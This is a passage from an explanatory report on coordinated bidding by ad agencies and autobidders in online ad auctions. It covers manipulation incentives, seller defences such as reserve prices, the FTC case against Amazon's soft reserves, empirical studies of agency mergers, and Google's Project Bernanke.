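The common agent therefore has to enforce the agreement, which it does by entering the bids itself. A client can cheat only by bidding through a second account or by moving its campaign elsewhere. A single retailer with many campaigns doesn't have this problem, but an agency serving rivals has to offer each of them enough to stay. In the two-member example, the strong client would raise its value from $5 to $6 by leaving.

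### Misreported values, targets and budgets

An agent that controls the bids may still depend on its clients for information. Without the ring centre's payments, a member can gain by exaggerating its value. An agency that predicts sales with its own software can prevent clients from lying about the value of particular slots. But each client still states its return target, and the coordinator divides values by that target before comparing them.

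If the strong member in the earlier example reports a target of 0.4 instead of 1, its values of $10 and $2 count as $25 and $5. Both exceed the weak member's $4, so the strong member becomes the representative every time. It wins $6 of true value per auction at an average price of $3.50 and easily meets its true target. The weak member can respond by reporting a target of 0.1, which makes its $4 count as $40. It then wins every slot and still has a true surplus of $0.50 per auction. Once both members lie, the coordinator can no longer tell who values a slot more. Guan and colleagues leave the case of unknown values to later work, and Romano and colleagues assume that the agency knows the values.

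Advertisers may have reason to mislead their autobidders even without a coalition. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example in which two value maximisers with budgets of $20 and $49 compete in four second-price auctions.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A (budget $20) | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
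| Value to B (budget $49) | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If A reports its true budget, then in one stable outcome A bids 0.7 times its values and B bids 0.91 times its own. A wins the first two slots, worth 42.1, for $19.11. If A reports a budget of only $10, the only stable allocation gives it the first three slots, worth 72.1, for $10. A's software now bids its full values, so B would have to pay $50 for slots 3 and 4 together, $1 more than B's budget.

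The better allocation is also stable when A reports $20, so A's lie helps only by ruling out the worse one. Alimohammadi and colleagues call an auction incentive compatible only if the worst outcome of an honest report is at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider this test too strict and instead compare the worst outcomes with each other and the best with each other. By either comparison, an advertiser with a target cost per acquisition gains nothing in second-price auctions by reporting a stricter target than its true one. They exclude looser targets because these could lead the software to break the advertiser's true constraint. A coalition member with unused surplus has room to report a looser target without breaking that constraint, so their result doesn't rule out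 the lies in the two-member example.

Chen and colleagues examine budget misreporting in coalitions whose members are alike. Under coordinated pacing, a member cannot raise its surplus by understating its budget. Under independent bidding, understating its budget can raise a member's surplus slightly but not the value it wins. This differs from the four-slot example because the assumptions behind these results allow only one stable outcome. In a test with two independent bidders whose true budgets were 0.5 per auction, one reported 0.49. Its surplus rose by about 0.003 and its rival's by about 0.006, while the value it won fell by about 0.007. That exchange would benefit a utility maximiser but not a value maximiser. Whether members can gain by misreporting budgets under the hybrid algorithm is still an open question.

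## How the auction format and the seller's pricing rules change the outcome

The coalitions discussed so far bid in second-price auctions for one slot at a time, and the seller does not react to them. Search engines sell several slots in each auction, many ad exchanges use first-price auctions, and any seller can change its reserve price. These differences affect how much a coalition can save and whether its members have a reason to cheat.

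### An agency that bids for several slots

Decarolis and colleagues model an agency that sets the bids of some of the advertisers competing for a page of search ads. The advertisers are utility maximisers without RoS constraints, and they all know each other's values per click. Decarolis and colleagues defend this last assumption by pointing out that advertisers can easily learn their rivals' bids by varying their own. The agency maximises its clients' total surplus without moving money between them, and it anticipates how independent advertisers will respond to its bids.

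In a VCG auction, independent advertisers bid their true values whatever the agency does. In a GSP auction, a whole range of bids would win an advertiser the same slot at the same price, so the model needs a rule for choosing one. It assumes that an independent advertiser bids the amount that makes it indifferent between keeping its slot at the current price and moving up one slot at a price equal to its own bid:

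b = v − (x/x′)(v − p).

Here v is the advertiser's value per click, x and x′ are the clicks from its own slot and the slot above, and p is its current price per click, which equals the next bid below its own. If that bid falls, the advertiser's current slot becomes a better deal, so it lowers its own bid. Without coordination, this rule leads to the same allocation and payments as VCG.

The agency also has to keep its clients, so it may pass up bids that would raise their combined surplus. Suppose five advertisers value a click at $40, $25, $20, $10 and $9, and a VCG auction sells four slots that bring 20, 10, 9 and 1 clicks. The agency represents the $40, $25 and $9 advertisers. It bids zero for the $9 client and just over $20 for the $25 client, which gets the second slot and a surplus of $150. Moving the $25 client to the third slot would raise the clients' combined surplus by $5, because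 the $40 client's surplus would rise from $500 to $510, but the $25 client's would fall to $145.

The $25 client would then leave. The agency would go on bidding for the other two and keep the $9 client's bid at zero, so the departing client would earn $150 on its own. If its departure ended all coordination, it would earn only $141 and would accept the lower slot instead. Decarolis and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that coordination would end, because an agency doesn't dissolve when one client leaves. They therefore require that no client can gain by leaving while the agency keeps coordinating the rest. They prove that, under this condition, every advertiser in a VCG auction gets the same slot as it would under competition, and the agency's only effect is to lower prices.

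### How a low bid lowers an independent advertiser's bid

In the main example, five advertisers value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and four ad slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The agency bids for the advertisers who value a click at $5 and $3. The table shows the bids in a generalized second-price (GSP) auction.

| Advertiser | No agency | Agency whose bids must look competitive | Agency without that requirement |
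|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (client) | Highest | Highest | Highest |
| $4 | $3.15 | $2.90 | $2.80 |
| $3 (client) | $2.30 | $1.80 | Just over $1.60 |
| $2 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| $1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Seller's revenue | $96 | $86 | $82 |

Bids look competitive if independent advertisers with some set of values could have placed them. A $1.80 bid for the client whose value is $3 looks competitive because an independent advertiser with a value of $2 would bid that much in the same position. An observer who sees only one auction and doesn't know the clients' values therefore has no evidence of coordination.

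The $3 client gains nothing from lowering its bid, because it pays the $1.60 bid below it in every case. The direct benefit goes to the $4 advertiser, a non-client, which now pays $1.80 a click instead of $2.30 and saves $5 on its 10 clicks. Its cheaper slot gives it less reason to compete for the top one, so its bid falls from $3.15 to $2.90. The $5 client pays that bid on 20 clicks and saves $5.

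All of the agency's gain in this example comes from this indirect effect. The independent advertiser saves as much as the agency's client does, whereas a coalition of value maximisers takes slots from outsiders.

In a VCG auction, the agency lowers the $3 client's bid to just over $2, and revenue falls from $96 to $86. The $4 advertiser still bids $4. The $3 client's bid helps set what both advertisers above it pay, so lowering it directly saves each of them $5.

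VCG is known to be vulnerable to collusion because one low bid reduces every payment above it. In a GSP auction, a low bid directly reduces only one payment, but the indirect effect removes this advantage. Decarolis and colleagues prove that if the agency's bids must look competitive, the direct and indirect effects together cost a GSP seller exactly as much as collusion costs a VCG seller. Without this requirement, the GSP seller earns no more than the VCG seller, and sometimes less, even if the agency must leave every advertiser in its efficient slot.

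An agency free of both requirements can also change who gets which slot under GSP. In another example, eight advertisers compete for seven slots, and the agency bids for the two that value a click at $10.20 and $10.10. It lowers the $10.10 client's bid so far that the slot just above this client becomes cheap. An independent advertiser that values a click at $10.30 then bids only $9.12 to take that slot. The $10.20 client outbids it with $9.50 and gets 20 clicks instead of 10, although it values each click less than the independent advertiser does.

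The seller's loss also depends on where an agency's clients rank. If values and clicks fall by equal steps from one position to the next, the seller loses more when the clients rank next to each other or near the bottom. A low-placed client wins few clicks, but its bid affects the prices of all the slots above it.

### Why competing agencies may not help

Splitting clients between rival agencies sometimes restores part of the seller's revenue. In the five-advertiser example, Decarolis and colleagues' formulas show a VCG seller's revenue falling from $96 to $60 when one agency bids for everyone except the $3 advertiser. Revenue is $78 if one agency bids for the $5 and $4 advertisers and a rival bids for the $2 and $1 advertisers.

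A different split leaves no stable set of bids. Suppose the first agency has the $5 and $2 advertisers and the second has the $4 and $1 advertisers. The second agency wants its $1 client to bid zero, which makes the slots above cheaper. The first agency then wants its $2 client to bid barely more than zero. The second agency can now move its $1 client up a slot at almost no cost, so it raises that bid. If the first agency bids high enough to prevent this, the second lowers its client's bid back to zero, and the cycle repeats.

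Decarolis and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever two clients of different agencies rank next to each other and neither is its agency's highest-value client. They compare it to the cycles in Overture's early first-price auctions, where bids eventually settled at very low levels. More competition between agencies could therefore make the market less stable without protecting the seller.

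### First-price auctions and the temptation to cheat

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a coalition saves money only if its representative bids less and its other members stay silent. In the saleroom example, where the members value an item at $10 and $8 and the outside bid is $5, the representative has to bid about $5.01 to save as much as the ring would in a second-price auction.

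This low bid lets the silenced member profit by cheating. If it secretly bids $5.02, it wins an item worth $8 to it and keeps a surplus of $2.98. In the second-price auction, it would have had to outbid $10 and take a loss. A value maximiser also benefits from cheating, because it gains $8 of value and more surplus to spend elsewhere. A first-price ring therefore needs a way to punish or prevent cheating, such as an agent that enters all the bids.

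The representative also has to guess the outside bid. If it thinks any bid from $0 to $10 is equally likely, a utility maximiser that values the item at $10 does best by bidding $5. If the outside bid is then $6, the ring loses an item that it values at $10. A ring in a second-price auction never loses an item that it values above the outside bid.

*Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025) studies coordination that needs no enforcement. A mediator draws a set of bidding strategies at random and recommends one to each bidder. If no bidder can expect to gain by ignoring its recommendation, the scheme is called a Bayes correlated equilibrium. A ring's instruction to stay silent while a partner wins at $5.01 would not meet this condition.

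The mediator must know how the bidders' values are distributed to find such a scheme, and Fu and Lin prove that it can learn enough from a sample of past values. If there are n bidders with independent and bounded values, it needs on the order of n/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the most a bidder is allowed to gain by disobeying.

The proof requires that bids never fall as bidders' values rise. Without that restriction, a finite sample could miss the values at which a rival bids unusually high or low, so the mediator could not estimate what bidders would earn. Fu and Lin show that every scheme passing the test satisfies the restriction, except at values so low that the bidder never wins.

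They suggest that coordination could help the seller by ending unstable bidding and by letting the mediator choose from more outcomes than independent bidders could reach. A mediator that works for the bidders could instead choose an outcome with low revenue. Their bidders are utility maximisers. The mediator advises all of them, so the results don't describe an agency that competes with bidders it doesn't advise.

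Guan and colleagues leave the problem of coalitions of RoS bidders in first-price and GSP auctions unsolved. Their surplus guarantee relies on truthful bidding being optimal, which it is not in either format.

### Raising the reserve price

A seller that suspects coordination can raise its reserve price, so that a winning coalition pays at least the reserve even when the outside bid is lower. This can work well against value maximisers. In the earlier market with four coalition members and one truthful outsider, all with values uniform between 0 and 1, a reserve of r raises the average price that a winning coalition pays from 1/2 to (1 + r²)/2. The coalition's highest value averages 0.8, so it can still afford every slot until r reaches about 0.775.

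| Reserve price | Revenue from coordinated value maximisers | Revenue from a classic ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.580 |
| 0.77 | 0.796 | 0.574 |
| 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.370 |

These figures are long-run averages per auction, including what the outsider pays. Independent value maximisers and the outsider together paid 0.811, so a reserve of 0.77 recovers nearly all the revenue the seller lost. A classic ring refuses any slot worth less than the reserve, but coordinated value maximisers buy those slots at a loss because they have surplus they can't otherwise use.

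If the reserve is slightly too high, the advantage disappears. At 0.9, the coalition can no longer afford every slot, its bids settle at about 1.16 times value, and a third of the slots go unsold. The seller also has to know that the members are coordinating. If they were bidding independently, competition would already have used up their surplus, and a reserve of 0.77 would leave slots unsold and reduce revenue.

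Some bidders on a real exchange have reacted to reserves in this way. In *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers*, Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme (2021) used an experiment that randomised reserve prices on Google's ad exchange, and found that a significant group of buyers lowered their bids when reserves went up. A utility maximiser in a second-price auction has no reason to do that, but a bidder that requires a minimum return does.

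The earlier four-auction example shows why. The autobidder's surplus of $7 on the first two slots let it take a $4 loss on the third. With a reserve of $7 in every auction, the first two slots cost $7 each instead of $4 and $5, which leaves a surplus of only $2. The autobidder can no longer cover the loss on the third slot, so it has to lower its bids from 1.6 to less than 1.5 times value. Its total payment falls from $21 to $14.

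Golrezaei and colleagues conclude that when similar buyers with such constraints bid independently, the best auction uses lower reserves than standard theory recommends, or even subsidises the winner. A seller facing both coalitions and independent advertisers would therefore have to compromise between a high reserve for the coalitions and a low one for the others.

### Reserves based on predicted values

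A platform that predicts each advertiser's value can give every bidder its own reserve price. *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* proves that reserves set slightly below bidders' values can raise both revenue and total value when bidders are value maximisers. For utility maximisers, reserves usually raise revenue without improving total value.

Such a reserve would prevent the coordination in the earlier two-slot example, where member A paid $4 for a $10 slot and used the surplus to cover a $3 loss on a second one. If the platform charges A at least 80% of its predicted value, A pays $8 for the first slot and has only $2 left, which can't cover the loss. The second slot then goes to the outsider, and the seller collects at least $18, as it would if the members competed.

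The method depends on accurate predictions. If the platform overestimated A's value as $15, the reserve would be $12, and A could buy the slot only at a loss. If the platform underestimated the value, the coalition would keep some of its savings. Advertisers also have to trust the platform to estimate their values honestly, even though it can make more money from a higher estimate.

### Designs that predict who is colluding

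The seller could also predict which bidders are colluding and ignore their bids when setting the price. Kudva and colleagues propose an auction of this kind for several identical items.

1. A classifier labels each bidder as a likely colluder or a likely non-colluder.
2. The seller computes one price from the lower bids of the likely non-colluders, chosen so that nobody whose bid enters the calculation can win.
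3. Likely non-colluders who bid more than this price buy first.
4. Likely colluders who bid more than the price buy whatever is left, at the same price.

If the labels are correct, colluders can't lower the price by withholding bids, because their bids aren't used to calculate it. They also can't crowd out honest bidders by overbidding, because honest bidders buy first. Truthful bidding is then optimal for everyone, including the coalition. With a single slot, a coalition that wins pays at least the highest outside bid, and the seller can charge more if its knowledge of bidders' values justifies a higher price. In that case, the design works much like a reserve price for the coalition.

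If the classifier labels a colluder as honest, the colluder can bid low and pull down the price, while an honest bidder labelled as a colluder loses its priority and may find nothing left to buy. Kudva and colleagues' guarantees on total value and on the value won by honest bidders get worse with the second type of error, so they recommend a classifier that labels too few bidders as colluders over one that labels too many.

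The simulations auctioned 10 items among 110 bidders. When 90% of the bidders colluded, revenue in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction fell to 49% of its level without collusion if bidders' values were uniformly distributed, and to 39% if they were exponentially distributed. With perfect labels, the new design kept at least 93% of revenue in the uniform case and at least 80% in the exponential case.

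Even random labels helped to avoid the worst outcomes. Kudva and colleagues labelled bidders by a coin toss and measured revenue, total value and the value won by honest bidders at all levels of collusion, each as a percentage of its collusion-free result. The lowest percentage was 80% with uniformly distributed values and 57% with exponentially distributed ones, compared with 49% and 39% under VCG and 24% and 38% under a fixed posted price.

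Giving priority to honest bidders can reduce efficiency, because a bidder whose value is just above the price can win an item that a suspected colluder values far more. The seller also needs to know the distribution of values to choose the price well. The design assumes that each bidder wants one item and maximises utility. RoS bidders with spare surplus would be willing to pay more than their values, so the proof of truthful bidding doesn't cover them.

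### Soft reserves and the case against Amazon

All these defences can leave a slot unsold or give it to a bidder that values it less. A seller can avoid unsold slots with a soft reserve, which raises the price a winner pays but never disqualifies its bid. Suppose the highest bid is $10 and the next is $6. With a soft reserve of $8, the winner pays $8 instead of $6. With a soft reserve of $12, the winner pays its full $10 bid, whereas an ordinary reserve of $12 would leave the slot unsold.

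When the winning bid is below the seller's soft reserve, the winner pays its own bid whether or not anyone else competes. A coalition therefore saves nothing by keeping its other members from bidding. It can save money only by lowering its representative's bid, as in a first-price auction. But the seller charges independent advertisers the same way, and those who believe they are in a second-price auction have no reason to bid less.

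In August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sued Amazon over this practice (FTC, 2026, *FTC, States Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme*). They allege that Amazon deceived advertisers by describing its search ad auctions as second-price while adding an undisclosed soft reserve from 2019 onwards. The suit does not accuse advertisers of collusion. The FTC quotes an internal document that calls the source of the higher price an "invented auction participant", and estimates that the practice likely cost advertisers tens of billions of dollars.

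*Amazon charged advertisers their full bid 79% of the time, FTC says* (Rijo, 2026) reports the complaint's figures on how often advertisers paid their own bids for Sponsored Products, Amazon's ads for individual items. The alleged share was 4% in the autumn of 2020, between 30% and 40% in 2021, 70% in 2022 and 79.1% in 2024. These figures don't measure overpayment, since an advertiser that paid its bid of $10 might have faced a rival bid of $9.90 or $2.

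Amazon denies that it misled advertisers or harmed them. It says the soft reserve is an estimate of what a placement is worth, and that it introduced the reserve after its ranking began to favour relevant ads over high bids and prices fell. It also says its campaign tool has described the bid as a maximum since 2018. According to Amazon, the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, while the average winning bid fell by half. If so, the average charge at least doubled as a share of the average winning bid. That is consistent with the allegation that charges moved closer to bids, but it doesn't establish why.

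Amazon's main economic argument is that advertisers and their software respond to actual costs and sales, not to descriptions of the auction. As an example, it reports that when one advertiser stopped bidding on certain keywords, its competitors' average bids fell from $15.96 to $2.74. This is a single case chosen by a defendant, but it resembles the indirect effect in Decarolis and colleagues' model, in which independent advertisers bid less after an agency lowers a client's bid.

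The suit is in federal court in Washington state, where Amazon has said it will defend itself. In early November 2026, the FTC and the states filed a less redacted version of the complaint, according to Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026). Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* describes new allegations that Amazon secretly raised prices by as much as 250% to gain $87 million in revenue.

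### Why advertisers may not notice

Whether advertisers can learn to bid less depends on what the seller reports to them. In *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions*, Gans (2026) compares two kinds of report. An aggregate report gives the advertiser its win rate and average charge. A flagged report also marks every win where the charge equalled the bid. Gans, who has consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters, analyses the pricing rule as alleged and does not judge whether the allegations are true.

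An advertiser that always bids the same amount cannot detect a soft reserve from aggregate reports, because a high average charge looks just like the result of strong competition. If it trusts the description of the auction as second-price, it bids its value every time and sees no reason to adjust. To find out, it would have to vary its bids. In a genuine second-price auction, lowering a bid doesn't change the price of the slots the advertiser still wins, but under a soft reserve it often does.

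An advertiser that only mildly suspects a soft reserve is slow to detect one. If it aims to maximize its profit in each auction, it lowers its bid by an amount at most proportional to its suspicion, and a small cut reveals little. Gans proves a lower bound on the number of auctions the advertiser needs before it considers a soft reserve more likely than not, and this bound is inversely proportional to its initial suspicion. The bound is therefore ten times as high for an advertiser that starts with a 1% suspicion as for one that starts with 10%.

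With flagged reports, the first flag is enough if bidders never tie exactly. The advertiser's total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, regardless of how long the campaign runs or how much the advertiser trusted the seller at first. Amazon's argument about learning therefore holds in Gans's model if reports are flagged, but fails for trusting advertisers if reports are aggregated. The complaint alleges that Amazon's reports made it hard to compare charges with bids.

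Once similar advertisers all know about a soft reserve, they lower their bids until the seller earns no more than in a second-price auction. Any extra revenue from such advertisers comes from those that have not yet lowered their bids. While only some have done so, an uninformed advertiser may also outbid an informed one that values the slot more.

Gans's advertisers maximise profit. An RoS autobidder would respond to a soft reserve without detecting it, because its algorithm lowers its bids when higher charges reduce its surplus. But Feng and colleagues' algorithm never bids below value, so it can't earn surplus on a slot for which it pays its own bid. If the autobidder in the four-auction example always paid its own bid, the best it could do without bidding below value would be to win the first two slots, worth $16, for $16. In a genuine second-price auction, it would win $24 of value for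 $21. The advertiser would meet its target return in both cases, so checking the return would not reveal that it had lost a third of its sales.

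## What is known about coordinated bidding in real ad markets

An agency can coordinate bids only if more than one of its clients wants the same slot. In 2016, Merkle, a large US marketing agency, ran the campaigns of two charities, Habitat for Humanity and the Salvation Army. Decarolis and colleagues found both charities bidding on hundreds of the same Google keywords.

| Keyword | Average cost per click | Habitat's rank | Salvation Army's rank |
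|---|---|---|---|
| habitat for humanity donations pick up | $4.01 | 1 | 4 |
| charities to donate furniture | $1.08 | 3 | 9 |
| donate online charity | $0.93 | 11 | 10 |
| website for charity donations | $0.90 | 11 | 6 |
| salvation army disaster relief fund | $0.03 | 2 | 1 |
| giving to charities | $0.05 | 8 | 5 |

For the keyword "salvation army disaster relief fund", Habitat ranks directly below the Salvation Army, so in a GSP auction Habitat's bid sets the Salvation Army's price. Merkle could reduce that price by lowering Habitat's bid. A click on this keyword costs only 3 cents, but a low price alone is not evidence of coordination, since a click on "giving to charities" costs only 5 cents even though two other advertisers rank between the charities. The data contains ranks and average prices but no bids.

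Mergers between agencies create more cases where one network represents advertisers bidding on the same keywords. The Aegis-Dentsu network bought Merkle in July 2016. Merkle's clients included Dell and Samsung, while Aegis-Dentsu already represented Apple, HP and Intel. For each of seven Merkle clients, between 12% and 37% of the keywords it bid on from June 2015 to January 2017 also had a bid from an Aegis-Dentsu client. Many of these overlaps continued after the purchase, so the network did not assign every keyword to a single client.

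The most recent broad count of keywords with shared agency representation uses Google search data from January 2017. *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues, 2023) matched about 6,000 large US advertisers to their agencies and to the most frequently searched keywords. Of the 2,113 keywords sampled, 1,102 had at least one ad placed through an agency. On 449 keywords, or 21% of the sample and 41% of those with agency ads, two or more advertisers shared an agency or network. Such groups of advertisers, or coalitions, typically had two members, and no keyword had two rival coalitions.

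Clients of the same agency network overlap less often on less popular keywords. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019) examined millions of keywords from 2014 to 2017, many of them long and specific phrases. Of the keywords with at least one client of an agency network, 15% had two or more from the same network. By 2017 the four largest networks accounted for 74% of the search volume in the data.

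Both counts treat clients of different agencies as a coalition if the agencies belong to the same network. This is appropriate when the network's trading desk sets all the bids, but it overstates joint control when the agencies bid separately. The figures are also almost ten years old and cover only search ads.

### A test for coordinated bids

An agency with two clients in an auction may still bid for each of them separately. To tell the difference, the 2023 paper uses the fact that, in its model of GSP auctions, an independent advertiser's bid reveals how much it values a click. Rearranging the bidding rule from the agency model gives

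v = (x′b − xp)/(x′ − x),

where b is the advertiser's bid, p is the next bid below it, and x and x′ are the clicks from its own slot and from the slot above.

In the earlier example, five advertisers value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and an agency bids for the $5 and $3 advertisers. The $3 client's slot brings 5 clicks and the slot above brings 10. If the client competes, it bids $2.30 and the next bid down is $1.60, so its implied value is (10 × 2.30 − 5 × 1.60)/5 = $3. The same formula gives $2 for the advertiser just below. The test statistic, J, is the difference between these two implied values.

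| How the agency bids for the $3 client | Bid | Client's implied value | Implied value of the advertiser below | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if independent | $2.30 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Coordinated, but made to look competitive | $1.80 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 0 |
| Coordinated without disguise | Just over $1.60 | About $1.60 | $2.00 | About −$0.40 |

The disguised client bids like an advertiser with a value of $2, which lowers J to zero. A negative J is inconsistent with independent bidding in the model, because the client would then rank above an advertiser that values the slot more.

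A single auction with J at zero doesn't prove coordination, since the client might value a click at $2. Repeated auctions are more informative because search engines multiply each bid by a constantly changing quality score, which partly reflects how likely people are to click on the ad. After the test adjusts all bids for quality, an independent advertiser's J rises and falls with the scores, while an agency disguising coordinated bids changes its client's bid each time to keep J at zero.

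In 100,000 simulated auctions based on this example, J separated the three kinds of bidding completely when bidders knew their quality scores exactly. The results overlapped when bidders' beliefs about their scores were typically off by 5%, and overlapped more at 10%. Earlier research on search auctions suggests that an average error of about 5% is realistic.

The real data comes from the internal records of a large search engine that Decarolis and colleagues are not allowed to name. It covers 71 popular keywords on 12 days around the end of 2010, and on each keyword one agency bid for exactly two advertisers. For each keyword, they calculated J for the lower-ranked client in every auction, along with a 95% confidence interval for the median. They classified a keyword as competitive if the whole interval was above zero, mildly coordinated if it included zero, and strongly coordinated if it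 was entirely below zero. They found 32 competitive keywords, 36 mildly coordinated ones and 3 strongly coordinated ones, so the test flagged 55% of the keywords as coordinated.

### What could cause false positives

The test flags a keyword unless the data clearly shows competition. If a client competes but values a click only slightly more than the advertiser below it, J is slightly positive, and a little noise or a small number of auctions can extend the interval to zero. Almost all the flagged keywords had intervals that included zero, and only three had the negative J that independent bidding cannot explain in the model.

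A client may also bid low, and so produce a low J, for reasons unrelated to its agency. It may be saving its budget for later in the day, or it may overestimate its quality score and so expect its current slot to cost less than it does. Auctions on the same keyword also tend to resemble one another, so confidence intervals calculated as if they were independent are too narrow, even with thousands of auctions. Using the mean of J instead of the median also changes the classification substantially, because a few extreme values can shift the mean.

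The best control would be similar keywords on which no agency had two clients, but the search engine didn't provide any. The researchers instead calculated J from public Yahoo! data for early 2008, when they believe agency bidding was uncommon. The median J was about 0.07, as expected under competition. When they flagged every keyword with a median J below this benchmark, the share of keywords flagged rose from 55% to 70%. But the Yahoo! data doesn't identify agencies, and the researchers had to infer its quality scores from bids and ranks.

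The test can also miss coordination. If an agency gives each client different keywords or audiences, its clients never bid in the same auction, so there is no low bid to detect.

### How much revenue the search engine may have lost

For the 36 mildly coordinated keywords, the researchers estimated what the search engine would have earned under competition. They could calculate the independent advertisers' values from their bids, but could find only a range for the agency's lower-ranked client. In the five-advertiser example, the $3 client ranks between independents that value a click at $4 and $2, so its rank shows only that its value is between $2 and $4. The method uses the highest possible value, $4, which puts competitive revenue at $106. The seller actually collects $86, so the estimated loss is $20, twice the true loss of $10.

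The method estimates that competition in the real auctions would have raised the search engine's revenue by at most 7.9% on average, with a 95% interval of 5.3% to 10.4% around this upper limit. The actual loss could be below 5.3%, because coordination would have cost the search engine nothing if the clients' true values were at the bottom of their possible ranges.

About three quarters of the 7.9% would have come from higher payments by independent advertisers. This matches the indirect effect in the agency model.

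### What agency mergers did to Google's revenue

Decarolis and Rovigatti examine whether Google earns less from a group of keywords when fewer agencies control the bidding. They do not look at individual bids.

Comparing advertisers before and after they join an agency could be misleading. In one dataset, advertisers that joined an agency roughly doubled the number of keywords they used, and their average cost per click fell from about $4 to $3. But some of them may have been overpaying before joining because they were bad at bidding. A sudden rise in a product's popularity could also affect both Google's revenue and advertisers' choice of agency.

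They therefore use 21 acquisitions of agencies by networks between 2014 and 2017. A network that buys an agency gains clients in many markets at once, which changes concentration in each of them, but it is unlikely to have bought the agency because of prices in any one market.

The researchers grouped keywords into markets, first by meaning and then by which advertisers bid on them. The average market had 37 keywords and four advertisers. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one agency or network has the whole market. If agencies with shares of 17.5% and 7% merge and keep their clients, the index rises by 2 × 17.5 × 7 = 245 points. The researchers calculated this expected rise for each merger from the previous year's shares. They then used only that part of the change in concentration to estimate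 the effect on revenue, a method called an instrumental variable strategy.

The average observed increase in markets affected by a merger was also 245 points, and the estimates imply that an increase of this size lowers Google's revenue by 11.3%. The reported standard error gives a range of roughly 5.5% to 17%. An ordinary regression without the merger data gives a smaller effect of about 5%.

The researchers conclude that lower prices drive the 11.3% fall in revenue, but prices account for only part of it. The estimates imply that the average cost per click drops by about 3% for the same increase in concentration. The effects on search volume and on the number of keywords are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

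The revenue figures are also estimates, built from average prices, search volumes and click rates. The result depends on how the researchers define a market. When they treat whole industries as markets, the effect changes sign and becomes implausibly large. The main estimate partly compares different markets within the same theme, so it could also reflect lasting differences between markets where the merging agencies overlapped and those where they did not.

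A fall in price after a merger has several possible causes. The network may lower its clients' bids, as in the theory of agency bidding. It may divide customers between its clients, for example by showing one client's ads in some postcodes and another's elsewhere. After mergers, advertisers also bid less on rivals' brand names. Pooling data can improve the clients' ads and quality scores, which lowers the price of a click without weakening competition. A large network may also negotiate better terms by threatening to move its spending to another platform.

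When the agency network MDC bought the agency Forsman, about two thirds of the keywords that the two sets of clients shared in the year before or after the merger were shared only before it. When WPP, another network, bought SHIFT Communications, about a quarter were shared only before the merger and over a third only after it. MDC's clients may have stopped competing on many keywords, while WPP's competed for the same keywords more often, which gave their network more opportunities to coordinate bids within an auction.

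### Agencies as a counterweight to Google

Google earned between 75% and 80% of search advertising revenue from 2016 to 2018. Decarolis and Rovigatti argue that concentrated agencies offset some of this market power. When a seller already charges more than the competitive price, coordination among bidders could bring the price closer to it. If agencies pass the savings on to advertisers, consumers may eventually receive some of them through lower prices for goods.

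However, agencies may keep much of the saving. Decarolis and Rovigatti cite fees of about 17% of ad spending, though that figure comes from display advertising. Google has also responded by raising its reserve prices in May 2017 and reducing the number of ad slots. These changes can hurt small independent advertisers who never benefited from coordination. The 11.3% figure is a short-run effect that excludes such responses.

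The European Commission's *Google* (2025), a decision on display advertising, cites a lack of countervailing buyer power in its analysis of Google's dominance in ad-buying tools. The decision concerns a different market from the findings on search, so it doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason not to assume that agencies restrain Google in every market.

Google also offers advertisers its own bidding software, which lets them do without an agency. In an American Economic Association summary of the research, Decarolis warns that this kind of integration could help platforms keep their monopoly power. In a documented case from Google's display advertising business, the company ran the exchange and also altered many buyers' bids.

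### Project Bernanke

In December 2013, Google introduced a secret program called Project Bernanke for Google Ads, the tool through which mostly smaller advertisers buy ads on other websites. The program applied only to sales on AdX, Google's own ad exchange. Google had noticed that about half of the ad slots offered on AdX were going unsold, according to the federal judge Castel (2025) in *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. The program lowered advertisers' bids for some slots and used the savings to bid for others.

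Google Ads had been submitting two bids to AdX auctions. The US Justice Department's complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Google manipulates its fees to keep more high value impressions out of the hands of rivals*, gives an example in which the two highest bids from Google's advertisers are $1.00 and $0.96 per thousand views. In a second-price auction, the publisher benefits from the lower bid because it sets the price when the higher one wins.

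AdExchanger's *More details revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue in newly unsealed Google suit* reports that auctions under Bernanke resembled third-price auctions. The states suing Google alleged that it paid publishers based on a lower bid, charged advertisers based on a higher one, and kept the difference or used it to raise bids in later auctions.

Suppose the best competing bid for the first slot is $0.60. A second slot has a reserve price of $0.65, and the only interested advertiser is a Google Ads client that bids $0.50. Google Ads normally keeps 14% of what advertisers pay. The table ignores any separate fee for the exchange and uses the states' account of what Google charged.

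| Per thousand views | Both bids submitted | Second bid suppressed and savings reused |
|---|---|---|
| First slot: advertiser pays | $0.96 | $0.96 |
| First slot: publisher receives | $0.83 | $0.60 |
| Second slot: advertiser pays | Unsold | $0.50 |
| Second slot: publisher receives | Nothing | $0.65 |
| Google Ads keeps | 14% of payments | About 14% of payments |

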